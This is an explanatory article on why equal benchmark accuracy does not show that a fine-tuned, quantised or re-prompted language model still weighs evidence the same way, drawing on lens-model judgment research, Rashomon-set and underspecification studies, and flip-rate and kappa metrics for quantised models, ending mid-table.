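# Detecting changes in how a deployed AI model weighs evidence when its benchmark accuracy stays the same

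## What it means for a model to weigh evidence

A language model often has to answer a question using pieces of information that differ in reliability, such as the accounts of two witnesses, an old report and a new one, or a document and what the model learned in training. How strongly each piece affects the answer depends on the model and can change after the model has been tested and deployed. Developers may train it further, compress it to save money, or start giving it much longer documents. They often check afterwards that it still scores the same on standard tests, but the score can stay the same even if the model weighs evidence differently. Methods for detecting such a change come partly from the psychology of judgment and partly from research on the inner workings of neural networks.

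Suppose a parcel company uses an AI assistant to decide whether a parcel arrived. The assistant reads the driver's log and the customer's report, which usually agree. If the log records a delivery at 14:10 and the customer confirms it, the assistant answers "delivered". Occasionally, the log records a delivery but the customer reports an empty doorstep. The file also contains each source's track record, meaning how often it was right in earlier disputes that a door camera settled.

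### Naming a cue and using it

The log entry, the customer's report, the track records and the date of each report are all cues, meaning pieces of information in the input that can bear on the answer. A cue's evidence weight is how strongly it affects the model's answer when everything else stays fixed. An investigator can't observe this weight directly but can observe cue influence, which is the change in the model's choices when only that cue changes. For example, an investigator could have the assistant decide 100 disputes in which the driver has the better track record, then swap the two track records and run the disputes again with every other word unchanged. If the assistant sided with the driver in 80 disputes before the swap and 30 after it, the track record has an influence of 50 percentage points.

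Cue identification is a separate measurement of whether the model can state the cue correctly when asked directly. The investigator opens a fresh conversation, shows the model the same file and asks which source has been right more often. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, took both measurements on fictional disputes and found that a model can do well on identification even when the cue has no influence on its choices. Qwen3.8-27B, one of Alibaba's models, named the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, but swapping the sources' records did not change its choices.

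Zero influence is not necessarily an error. An unresolved dispute has no correct answer to score against, and Zhang and colleagues warn that heavier reliance on a cue doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. A company might even want the customer's word to prevail whatever the records show. The company should worry if the assistant now treats the records differently than it did when the company approved it.

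### What a benchmark records and what people change

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and accuracy is the share the model gets right. For the parcel assistant, it might be a thousand old cases in which someone later established where the parcel was. The score depends only on the final answers. Because the log usually matches the customer's account, an assistant that followed only the log would usually give the same answer as one that followed only the customer, so few benchmark cases would distinguish them.

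The reference version is the model as the company tested and approved it. The changed version is the same model after fine-tuning, quantisation or another change to how the company runs it. Fine-tuning and quantisation both change the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an answer.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new data or rewards. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as teaching the model to imitate example dialogues. Another method teaches it to prefer the better of two candidate answers. Training adjusts the parameters to bring the output closer to the target, but it doesn't require the model to rely on the same cues as before. If the parcel company fine-tunes its assistant on old cases that staff closed in the customer's favour to avoid an argument, the assistant may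 learn both to be polite and to give more weight to the customer's report.

Quantisation means storing a model's parameters at lower precision so that it costs less to run. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the number of values a parameter can take from about 65,000 to 16. This introduces rounding errors throughout the model, without anyone choosing to change its behaviour. Whether the errors affect the model's use of one cue more than another has to be measured.

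A longer input doesn't change the model's parameters. But if the company starts to attach forty pages of correspondence to each file, the same log entry is surrounded by far more text and may have less influence on the model's output. Input changes can have effects this large. Zhang and colleagues made source histories far more influential in two Qwen models by changing only the prompt. In such a case, we are comparing two kinds of input to the same model, and the company can reverse the shift by going back to short files.

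### Lower ability, different data, different confidence

If the influence of the track records drops from 50 points to 5, the changed version may simply have become worse at reading them. Identification questions check for this by asking the model which source is better. If it still answers correctly nearly every time, a failure to read the records is unlikely to explain the drop. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the small model Qwen3.5-4B named the better source only 19% of the time, so its weak response to swapped records is little evidence of how it weighs them. Another check is to add conclusive evidence, such as the door-camera record, and see whether the assistant follows it.

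The incoming cases can also change while the model stays the same. If a new crew marks parcels as delivered before leaving the depot, there will be more disputes and the log will be less reliable. The assistant's accuracy will fall and its mix of answers may shift, even though none of its weights have changed. Running both versions on the same stored files rules out a change in the cases as the explanation for any difference between them.

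Changes in expressed confidence are harder to interpret. The reference version might answer "delivered, 95 per cent certain" and the changed version "delivered, 70 per cent certain", even though exactly the same changes to the file would reverse both answers. The cues then have as much influence as before on the model's choices, but the general loss of confidence shrinks every cue's effect on its probabilities. An investigator who looked only at the track records could mistake this for a loss of trust in them. A change in how the model weighs the cues would instead reduce one cue's effect relative to another's.

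### The study of human judges

Psychologists developed most of these distinctions by studying people. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, trace them to the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model. In that model, a judge cannot observe a fact directly and must infer it from several fallible cues, which often overlap. Each cue has an ecological validity, which is how well it predicts the fact, and a utilisation, which is how much the judge relies on it. The new crew at the depot changes a cue's ecological validity, while a change in evidence weights is a change in utilisation.

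Kenneth Hammond took the lens model from perception to clinical judgment in 1955, and regression became the standard way to estimate utilisation. The investigator collects many judgments $J$ on cases with varying cues $C_i$ and fits

$$J = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i C_i$$

where each $\beta_i$ is the fitted weight of a cue and $\beta_0$ absorbs a general leaning towards one answer. In one study that Hammond reported, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from inkblot tests. Equations fitted on half of the patients predicted the clinicians' judgments of the other half with a median correlation of 0.85. They also showed some clinicians relying on invalid cues and others neglecting valid ones. The method works without correct answers, too. Dhami and Ayton gave 81 British judges 41 invented bail cases, which had no outcome to check against, and modelled the judges' decisions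 from the cues in the cases.

Researchers in this tradition also asked judges which cues they thought they had used, and compared the replies with the fitted weights. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarizes the results as showing that people have real but partial insight into their own weights, and that how much they appear to have depends on how it is measured. Insight into weights is different from cue identification, because a judge can know that a defendant has weak community ties and still be wrong about how much that fact swayed the decision.

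In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) applied the same kind of regression to language models, using only the models' decisions. Five models rated 600 applicants for consumer credit, half of them good risks and half bad. DeepSeek-v3.2 accepted 5.5% of the applicants and was 52.5% accurate, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted 68% and was 48.3% accurate. Their policies clearly differed, though their scores were similar. This is limited evidence, because they are different models rather than two versions of one, and both scores are close to the 50% expected by chance on an evenly split sample.

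Hammond and his colleagues went on to split accuracy itself into components. In the lens model equation,

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

$r_a$ is the correlation between the judgments and the truth, $R_e$ is how well the cues predict the truth, and $R_s$ is how closely the judge keeps to a fixed linear rule. $G$ is the match between the judge's rule and the best rule for the task. Hammond and Summers drew the corresponding distinction in 1972 between having knowledge and controlling its application. The second term covers non-linear patterns and is usually small. Because $G$, $R_e$ and $R_s$ are multiplied together, a higher value of one can make up for a lower value of another. With $R_e$ at 0.8 and the second term at zero, a judge with $G = 0.9$ and $R_s = 0.8$ reaches 0.58. A judge with a worse rule who applies it more steadily, with $G = 0.8$ and $R_s = 0.9$, reaches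 the same score. Dhami and Mumpower add that when cues correlate strongly, $G$ can stay high even though the judge's weights do not match the validities. This applies to the parcel assistant, whose two sources nearly always agree.

*Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971) found two schools that hardly communicated among the several hundred existing studies of how people use information in judgment. The regression school described how judges used cues, while the Bayesian school compared how people revised their opinions with what probability theory requires. Laubrock applied a Bayesian test to six open-weight language models and their post-trained versions. The models judged whether a human or an AI had written a text, and the prompt stated how common AI texts were. When that stated frequency changed, an ideal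 observer would shift its log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of one answer against the other) by exactly the change in the prior log-odds. The base models shifted theirs by less, and most of the post-trained models by more. Post-training therefore changed how much weight the models gave to a stated cue, but performance did not stay the same, because the post-trained models were on average worse at telling the texts apart.

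A single fitted weight can mislead if the weight changes from case to case. Brehmer (1972), in *Cue utilization and cue consistency in multiple-cue probability learning*, found that people's cue weights changed with cue consistency (roughly, whether the cues point the same way), and that the effect was stronger when the task was less predictable. Brehmer concluded that a linear model does not describe cue use adequately. For the parcel assistant, weights estimated from thousands of cases in which the log and the customer agree may therefore not hold when they disagree.

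Norman Anderson's information integration theory, the subject of a book he published in 1981, treats a judgment as a weighted average. Shanteau (1980), in *The Concept of Weight in Judgment and Decision Making*, gives the formula as

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the scale value of a cue, meaning where it points, $w_i$ is its weight, and the sum includes the judge's initial impression. A cue can gain impact through a change in either its scale value or its weight. If a log entry changes from "left at door" to "handed to resident", it points more firmly towards delivery, and the answer may move even though the log's weight has not increased.

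Averaging also makes weights relative. Without the initial impression, if the log has a weight of 2 and the customer's report has a weight of 1, the log has two thirds of the total weight. Adding a neighbour's statement with a weight of 1 reduces the log's share to a half, though neither the log nor the judge has changed. Birnbaum (1976) observed this pattern in people's predictions, where the effect of one cue shrank as more cues became available and as the other cue became more valid. A longer file can therefore reduce a cue's influence through ordinary averaging, even if the model handles long texts well.

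### What an investigator can get at

Which of these measurements an investigator can make on a language model depends on access. A company that rents a model through a provider's interface may see only its answers. Answers are enough for exchanging track records, for identification questions and for regression, but each one is only "delivered" or "not delivered", so detecting a small shift takes many cases. Some providers also return token probabilities. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. With these probabilities, an investigator can see "delivered" fall from 0.95 to 0.60, a change that might not show in the answers because "delivered" is still the most likely one.

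Anyone with a model's full parameters can examine its internal states. Laubrock points out that researchers who study human judgment can only infer cue use from the judgments, whereas researchers who study a language model can record, replace and restore every internal state. Laubrock therefore divides the judge's side of Brunswik's lens into two steps, in which the model first encodes the cues in its internal states and then reads an answer out of those states. The parcel assistant could encode that the driver has the better record and still answer as if it had never received the records. Even full access to the changed version does not reveal what has changed. The company also needs the reference version, or at least its saved answers to a stored set of files, and a provider may have withdrawn the version that the company approved.

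## Why equal accuracy does not show equal use of evidence

Suppose the parcel company saved only the benchmark scores of its two versions, and each version got 90% of the thousand old cases right. The company would like to conclude that the changed version still weighs the driver's log and the customer's report as the reference version did. That doesn't follow, for four reasons:

1. Accuracy is an average over items, so it does not fix which items a version gets right.
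2. Where the cues agree, a right answer does not reveal which cue produced it.
3. Training can end in many different models with nearly equal scores.
4. Cases in use can separate cues that the benchmark kept together.

A model can change how it weighs evidence while its accuracy stays the same, because gains on some cases can offset losses on others and because different cues often support the same answer. Studies of repeated training show that models with the same score differ in how they weigh evidence. How much this difference matters depends on the cases that arrive after deployment.

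### What an average leaves open

Each benchmark item has one of four outcomes, depending on which of the two versions answer it correctly. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) arranges these outcomes in a table for a model and its quantised copy. In the table below, $a$ and $b$ are the accuracies of the reference and changed versions, and each $p$ is a share of the items.

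| | Changed version right | Changed version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference version right | $p_{11}$ | $p_{10}$ | $a$ |
| Reference version wrong | $p_{01}$ | $p_{00}$ | $1-a$ |
| Total | $b$ | $1-b$ | $1$ |

Someone who knows only the two scores knows the totals but not the four cells. The totals do put limits on $p_{11}$, the share of items that both versions get right. Because $p_{10} = a - p_{11}$ and $p_{01} = b - p_{11}$ can't be negative, $p_{11}$ can't exceed the smaller of the two accuracies. Because $p_{00} = 1 - a - b + p_{11}$ can't be negative either, $p_{11}$ must be at least $a + b - 1$. Together these give

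$$\max(0,\; a+b-1) \;\le\; p_{11} \;\le\; \min(a,b)$$

If both versions score 60%, the share of items that both get right can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. If that overlap is 60%, they get exactly the same items right. If it is 20%, each version also gets right another 40% of the items that the other gets wrong, so 80% of the items flip even though the scores are equal.

When both versions have accuracy $a$, the share of flips is $2(a - p_{11})$, where $p_{11}$ is the share of items both get right. It can't exceed $2(1-a)$ if accuracy is at least 50%. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proves a similar limit for two models, which can disagree on at most twice the first model's error rate plus any extra error we tolerate in the second. In the paper's example, four simple classifiers each misjudge a different 25 of 100 data points. All four are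 75% accurate, and any two disagree on 50 points, the maximum possible.

Two versions with equal accuracy can give different answers on at most 20% of items when their accuracy is 90%, and on at most 2% when it is 99%. If both versions score very high, they must therefore give mostly the same answers on the benchmark, but they may reach those answers in different ways.

### When the cues agree

Suppose the log and the customer's report are each right 90% of the time. The reference version always follows the log, and the changed version always follows the report. If the two sources make errors independently, both are right in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong in 1%. In the remaining 18%, exactly one source is right, so one version answers correctly and the other does not. Both versions score 90%, but comparing their saved answers would immediately reveal the difference.

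Now suppose the two sources agree on every benchmark case, perhaps because the staff who assembled the benchmark left out disputes they found hard to settle. Both sources are right in 90% of cases and both are wrong in the other 10%. The changed version gives the same answers as the original, although it no longer uses the log at all. Adding another thousand cases of the same kind would not reveal the change.

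Real benchmarks usually fall somewhere between these extremes. The assistant has only two possible answers, so whenever the log and the report disagree, one of them must be right, and switching from one source to the other flips the answer. Suppose they disagree in 20 of the thousand cases and each is right in ten of those. If the assistant switches completely from one source to the other, the company sees 20 answers flip, or 2% of the total, and an unchanged score.

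Marx and colleagues separate these two situations in a pair of diagrams. In one, two equally accurate classifiers make the same predictions on all the data but differ in how much weight they give each of two variables. In the other, their predictions conflict. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, call the first situation decision-basis multiplicity, where models reach the same prediction from different evidence. Access to probabilities may help here, because models with identical yes-or-no predictions can still assign conflicting risks to the same case, as *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) illustrates. But if the changed version follows the report exactly as confidently as the reference version followed the log, their probabilities will also match on every case where the report and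 the log agree.

Flips can also occur without any systematic change in the weights. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, explain how this happens when developers compress a model. They define the top margin as the gap in probability between a model's best and second-best answers. Compression adds noise to the probabilities, and when the margin is small, a little noise can swap the two answers.

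Such noise leaves accuracy roughly unchanged because wrong answers change more easily than right ones. Dutta and colleagues found that wrong answers tend to have smaller margins. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average margin of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model was 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. When a wrong answer to a four-option question changes, it has a somewhat better than one-in-three chance of becoming correct. Any right answer that changes becomes wrong, but right answers change less often, so the gains and losses roughly cancel.

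The parcel assistant could show the same pattern. Suppose 40 of the thousand cases are close to a tie, and the reference version gets 20 of them right. The company quantises the assistant, and rounding errors push each case slightly towards "delivered" or "not delivered" at random. If ten right answers become wrong and ten wrong ones become right, the company again sees 20 flips and an unchanged score. It saw the same result when the assistant followed the report instead of the log in a benchmark where the two disagreed 20 times, but here neither source has gained or lost weight overall.

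The cue that decides a model's answers can change without flipping any of them, so an absence of flips does not show that the weights stayed the same. Flips do not prove that the weights changed either, because noise can also cause them. To tell these cases apart, the company has to check which items flipped and what the cues were on those items, or change a cue and run the model again.

### How training produces different models with the same score

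This arithmetic does not show whether real models with equal scores use different evidence. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that several models can fit the same data equally well while giving different explanations of it. As Marx and colleagues recount, he named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting testimony.

Later authors turned the idea into a definition. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), the Rashomon set contains every model whose expected error is close to that of a reference model:

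$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}\,L(f,Z) \le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\text{ref}},Z) + \epsilon \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models under consideration, $L(f,Z)$ is the loss of model $f$ on a case $Z$, and $\epsilon$ is the extra loss we tolerate. The reference model can be a rule already in use, such as a hospital's flowchart for judging how serious an injury is. A company that approves any update whose accuracy falls by no more than half a percentage point has in effect set $\epsilon$ to 0.005, and it would approve every model in that set.

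*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) describes each model in such a set by how much it relies on every variable. It measures reliance as the change in loss when random draws replace the variable's real values. Scrambling the log entries lowers the accuracy of only the version that follows the log, and scrambling the reports lowers the accuracy of only the version that follows the report. The two versions therefore have opposite patterns of reliance, even though their loss on unscrambled data is the same. This measure is related to cue influence, but cue influence also includes changes in choices that don't affect the loss.

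Marx and colleagues studied how much predictions can vary among models with nearly equal accuracy, which they call predictive multiplicity. They measured it in two ways. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if one competing model replaced the current one. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competitor. They applied both measures to COMPAS data, which researchers use to study predictions of whether defendants will reoffend. A model 1% less accurate than the best one disagreed with it about more than 17% of the people, and 44% of the people had predictions that depended on which model was chosen. The researchers deliberately searched for these models, which are simple and linear, so the figures show what is possible rather than what an ordinary update would do.

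In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) asked whether ordinary training produces such differences without anyone looking for them. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data (data from the same source as the training data but not used in training). If developers check only held-out performance, which of those models they get depends on arbitrary choices.

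Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is how many days a person stays infectious. Early data determine this difference but not the two parameters separately. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. Under the usual equations, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 30% in the first case and under 5% in the second. A forecaster could not tell from the early data which peak to expect.

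Language models are a closer parallel to the parcel assistant. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were using shortcuts, simple rules that work on most examples but not for the right reason. One such rule is to answer "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. In MNLI, a standard dataset for the task, they counted 2,158 training examples that fit this rule and 261 that contradict it.

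They then wrote a test set, HANS, with many examples in which the shortcuts fail. For instance, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctors", although both sentences use the same words. Four models with high MNLI scores, including Google's BERT, were mostly less than 10% accurate on the examples where the shortcuts give the wrong answer, compared with 50% for guessing. Like the log and the customer's report, word overlap and real implication usually agree in the benchmark, so a model can rely on the wrong one and still score well.

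A second study, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), tested whether models with the same score rely on the shortcut equally. It compared 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, which differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of the final classifier. The models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and any two gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average. On HANS examples that swap subject and object, as in the example of the doctors and the lawyer, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

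*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups of these models, one that uses sentence structure and another that treats a sentence more like an unordered collection of words. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with five pre-trained versions of BERT, fine-tuning each 20 times. The 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main MNLI test. The rank correlation between that score and accuracy on HANS was 0.07, so choosing the model with the best benchmark score would have done little to avoid the shortcut.

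This is strong evidence that nearly identical training can produce different uses of evidence. But it compares parallel training runs, not a deployed model before and after an update. An update starts from a model that already does the task, and the updated model may stay closer to the original. BERT is also small and old by current standards.

Evidence on newer language models is less direct. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports repeatedly fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data with the same settings. The model's harmfulness score on a set of unsafe requests ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). This shows that chance can change a model's behaviour substantially, but a harmfulness score doesn't measure the weight of any cue. *Planted in Pretraining,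 Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes the effect of such randomness on biases in language models as still largely unexplored. Rababah and colleagues find that quantised language models often get different items right even when their accuracy hardly changes. Noise can also cause such differences, so this result supports the point about averages more than the point about cues.

Apicella and colleagues tested whether networks of similar accuracy rely on different evidence when they make the same prediction. They trained pools of 100 networks on image or tabular data, varying one source of randomness at a time, and compared which input features mattered most when two networks predicted the same class. These features often differed. The size of a Rashomon set, a group of models with similar accuracy, did not predict how much its members disagreed, either in their predictions or in the features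 behind them. The researchers scored features with attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction, and they caution that these scores are not a causal account of what happens inside the network.

Models from repeated training runs sometimes behave alike even when their parameters differ. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compared 15 adapters (small sets of extra parameters added to a frozen model) in models that predict brain activity, each trained from a different seed. The parameter changes were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.026, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. But their effects on the predictions correlated at 0.934, so the adapters computed nearly the same function. Neither equal scores nor large parameter differences are therefore enough to tell whether two models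 use evidence the same way.

### When use separates the cues

As long as the log and the report agree, it makes no practical difference which one the assistant follows. But suppose some customers notice that the changed version always believes them and begin to deny deliveries that they received. Out of every 100 cases, the two sources now disagree in 10, and the log is right in 8 of those. They agree in the other 90 and are right in 82. Both versions scored 90% on the benchmark, but on these cases the reference version, which follows the log, would still be 90% accurate (82 + 8), while the changed version, which follows the report, would drop to 84% (82 + 2).

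D'Amour and colleagues found this pattern in genetics. Researchers predict traits from many genetic variants, and neighbouring variants are often so strongly correlated that one can stand in for another. The team built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye, each using different stand-ins. All performed similarly on held-out British data, but their performance varied much more on people whom the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

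They also examined a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. The records include blood test results and the times staff ordered the tests. Staff order extra tests at unusual hours for patients they are worried about, so the timing can help predict an injury, but it also depends partly on the hospital's routines. The researchers trained 15 networks with similar scores, then shifted the recorded times and removed tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between networks. Two networks that differed only in their random seed responded very differently, and most decisions that flipped in one did not flip in the other.

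That spread distinguishes underspecification from an ordinary mismatch between test data and real use. If the new data were just harder, or if every model had to learn the timing cue to score well, we would expect all the networks to get worse in about the same way. But some relied on timing much less than others and had similar benchmark scores, so the networks did not need to rely heavily on timing to score well.

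### Could accuracy be enough after all?

A broader benchmark with many disagreements between the cues would help only if those disagreements affect the score. When the log and the report made independent errors, they disagreed on 18% of the items, but both versions still scored 90% because each source was right in half of the disagreements. In a thousand-case benchmark with 20 disagreements, switching from the log to the report would raise the score by just one percentage point even if the report were right in 15 of them. The company would probably accept that gain without investigating its cause.

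A broader benchmark separates only the cues its designers thought of, and ten cues already make 45 pairs, plus larger combinations. In the language inference experiments of D'Amour and colleagues, accuracy on one stress test (a test built to expose a particular weakness) usually did little to predict accuracy on another, so passing one is weak evidence about the rest. Even adding examples where two known cues conflict may not show which one the model uses. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy and colleagues noted that 133 of the 261 examples against the word-overlap rule contained a negation only in the first sentence. A model could get those right by learning a second shortcut about negation while still relying on word overlap.

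The proposal works best for a narrow task with a few known cues and settled answers, provided the developer reports accuracy on the conflicting cases separately. HANS worked this way. The proposal can't cover unresolved disputes, because they have no correct answer to score against.

Another objection is that a reweighting does no harm if it doesn't reduce accuracy in actual use. Dutta and colleagues partly agree, writing that accuracy may be sufficient when the real task closely resembles the benchmark, and that flips are only a warning, which may or may not lead to visibly worse results. A company that sorts its own old files, checks the results, and cares equally about every error may reasonably rely on the accuracy score alone.

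Two versions of the parcel assistant can each be wrong in 10% of cases and still harm different people. If the assistant wrongly follows the log, a customer pays for a parcel that never came. If it wrongly follows the report, the company pays for a parcel that arrived, or blames the driver who delivered it. Marx and colleagues argue that people whose outcome depends on the choice between equally accurate models should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result. The company may also not know how accurate the assistant is in use, because it learns the truth only in cases that a door camera or an investigation settles.

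The new weighting may also be an improvement. If the depot's new crew keeps logging deliveries too early, the customer may be right in most disagreements, and the version that follows the customer's report will do better. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on equally good models, notes that conflicting predictions can be harmful in medicine or law but are not inherently bad. They can be useful because they give developers a choice. In a preliminary test, D'Amour and colleagues trained the kidney-injury model without any time stamps and got the same held-out performance. A hospital that expects its routines to change would probably prefer that version. Among 100 BERT models that rated how similar two sentences were, the correlation between the models' ratings and the real gender balance of occupations ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 and was only weakly related to accuracy.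 A developer could choose a model that relies little on gender and lose almost no accuracy.

A change in weights is not a fault in itself, as this objection says. But the benchmark score was the same with and without the time stamps, so it gave no reason to prefer either model. The reason to prefer one came from knowing that test times depend on staffing and ward rounds. The parcel company needs similar knowledge about its drivers and customers to judge a new weighting, and it can only apply that knowledge if it knows the weighting has changed.

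## Changed answers and probabilities after quantisation

Suppose the parcel company cuts its costs by moving the assistant from 16-bit to 4-bit parameters, and has kept the reference version's answers to the thousand benchmark cases. It can run the quantised version on the same cases and compare the answers one by one. Any changed answer is unintended, because quantisation is meant only to make the same model less expensive to run. Researchers who made this comparison found that a quantised model can keep its accuracy while several per cent of its answers change between right and wrong. It is less clear whether those changes are random or favour one kind of evidence over another.

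### Measuring how far apart two versions are

Dutta and colleagues distinguish capability metrics, such as accuracy, which measure how well one model does, from distance metrics, which measure how much two models differ. Three distance metrics can be computed from only the two versions' answers and the answer key. They use the four shares from the earlier table of right and wrong answers, where $p_{10}$ is the share of items that only the reference version gets right.

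The flip rate is $p_{10} + p_{01}$, and correctness agreement is $p_{11}$, the share that both get right. Cohen's kappa measures how much more often the two versions are right or wrong together than they would be by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_o = p_{11} + p_{00}, \qquad P_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, $a$ and $b$ are the two accuracies, and $P_e$ is the agreement we would expect if the two versions erred independently. Kappa is 1 when the versions are right and wrong on exactly the same items, and 0 when their observed agreement equals $P_e$.

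Suppose both versions of the parcel assistant get 900 of the thousand cases right. They are both right in 870 cases and both wrong in 70, and each is right in 30 cases that the other gets wrong. The flip rate is 6% and correctness agreement is 87%. Observed agreement is 0.94, expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.12 / 0.18, or about 0.67. In the earlier example, where the assistant switched from the log to the customer's report and errors in the two sources were independent, observed agreement is 0.82, equal to expected agreement, so kappa is 0.

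Dutta and colleagues don't count a change from one wrong answer to another as a flip. They argue that users may not care about such changes, and that in tasks with free-form answers almost any two wrong answers differ a little. Counting these changes would raise the number of flips by 43% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

Two other metrics use the models' probabilities and need no answer key. For a reference version that gives option $v$ probability $p(v)$ and a changed version that gives it $q(v)$,

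$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}, \qquad \mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v)-q(v)|$$

KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, taken under the reference version, and its unit with natural logarithms is the nat. Total variation (TV) is the amount of probability that has moved from some options to others. Both are zero when the distributions are identical. In the two cases below, the same amount of probability moves away from "delivered":

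| | Reference: "delivered" | Quantised: "delivered" | TV | KL (nats) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close case | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.045 | changes |
| Clear case | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.094 | stays the same |

KL is twice as large in the clear case because "not delivered" went from very unlikely to fairly likely, yet the answer changes only in the close case. We can't predict from either metric whether a single answer will change unless we also know how close it was to a tie. Both metrics are much more informative over many answers.

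### How many answers change

Dutta and colleagues say they were the first to report that compression flips answers from correct to incorrect about as often as from incorrect to correct. They applied six quantisation schemes to five chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, and tested them on seven tasks. Accuracy usually stayed within two percentage points of the 16-bit original, and in most cases within one, but often 5% or more of the answers flipped. Only around 1% or less flipped under the scheme that stored the weights in 8 bits and left the model's intermediate values in 16.

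The highest flip rate on those seven tasks was 13.6%. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points in that case, so a company that checked it might have noticed a change. In other cases accuracy did not change. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, Dutta and colleagues measured the same accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model before and after 4-bit quantisation, although 6.1% of its answers flipped. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, Cohere's R+ model scored 69.5% in both 16 bits and 8 bits, although 12.4% of its answers flipped.

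The accuracy change and the flip rate together show how many answers changed in each direction. On MMLU, 4-bit quantisation lowered the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model by 0.78 points and flipped 5.65% of its answers, so about 3.2% of all answers went from right to wrong and about 2.4% went from wrong to right. Quantisation changed 5.0% of the original model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. The original was wrong on 37% of the items, so the changed wrong answers make up about 4.9% of the test. Half of them became right, which offset most of the losses.

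Larger models had fewer flips. At 4 bits on MMLU, the flip rates for the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter Llama 2 chat models were 10.7%, 8.1% and 5.7%. Harder tasks usually produced more flips, probably because the models' top answers are close to tied on more of the questions. Flips also occurred without quantisation. When the researchers deleted a model's last layers one by one, its MMLU accuracy hardly changed, but flips rose almost linearly with the number of layers removed.

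To test whether imprecision alone could cause flips, Dutta and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to the weights of Llama 3 8B instead of quantising it. On GSM8K, accuracy went from 49.4% to 49.0%, with 8.2% flips. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it went from 53.2% to 53.5%, with 6.1% flips. Random noise can therefore cause flips while barely changing accuracy, as quantisation does. Quantisation errors may still have a pattern, but flips at equal accuracy are not evidence of one.

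It is harder to tell whether users would notice the flips. The team had GPT-4 rate the compressed models' replies in MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. The rating of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fell from 7.43 out of 10 to 7.06 at 8 bits and 7.02 at 4 bits. But the 13-billion-parameter model's rating rose from 6.52 to 6.81 at 4 bits, which the researchers attributed to noise in GPT-4's judgments. The evidence that flips come with worse replies therefore comes mainly from the larger models.

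Rababah and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters at precisions from 8 bits down to 2. They proposed correctness agreement as a metric and reported it alongside accuracy. The last two columns below show the flip rate and kappa computed from those two figures for four of their results.

| Model and test | Bits | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correctness agreement | Flip rate | Kappa |
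|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 6 | 45.7% | 47.6% | 43.6% | 6.1% | 0.88 |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 2 | 45.7% | 46.4% | 42.3% | 7.5% | 0.85 |
| Vicuna-7B, Winogrande | 6 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 29.4% | 45.2% | 0.09 |
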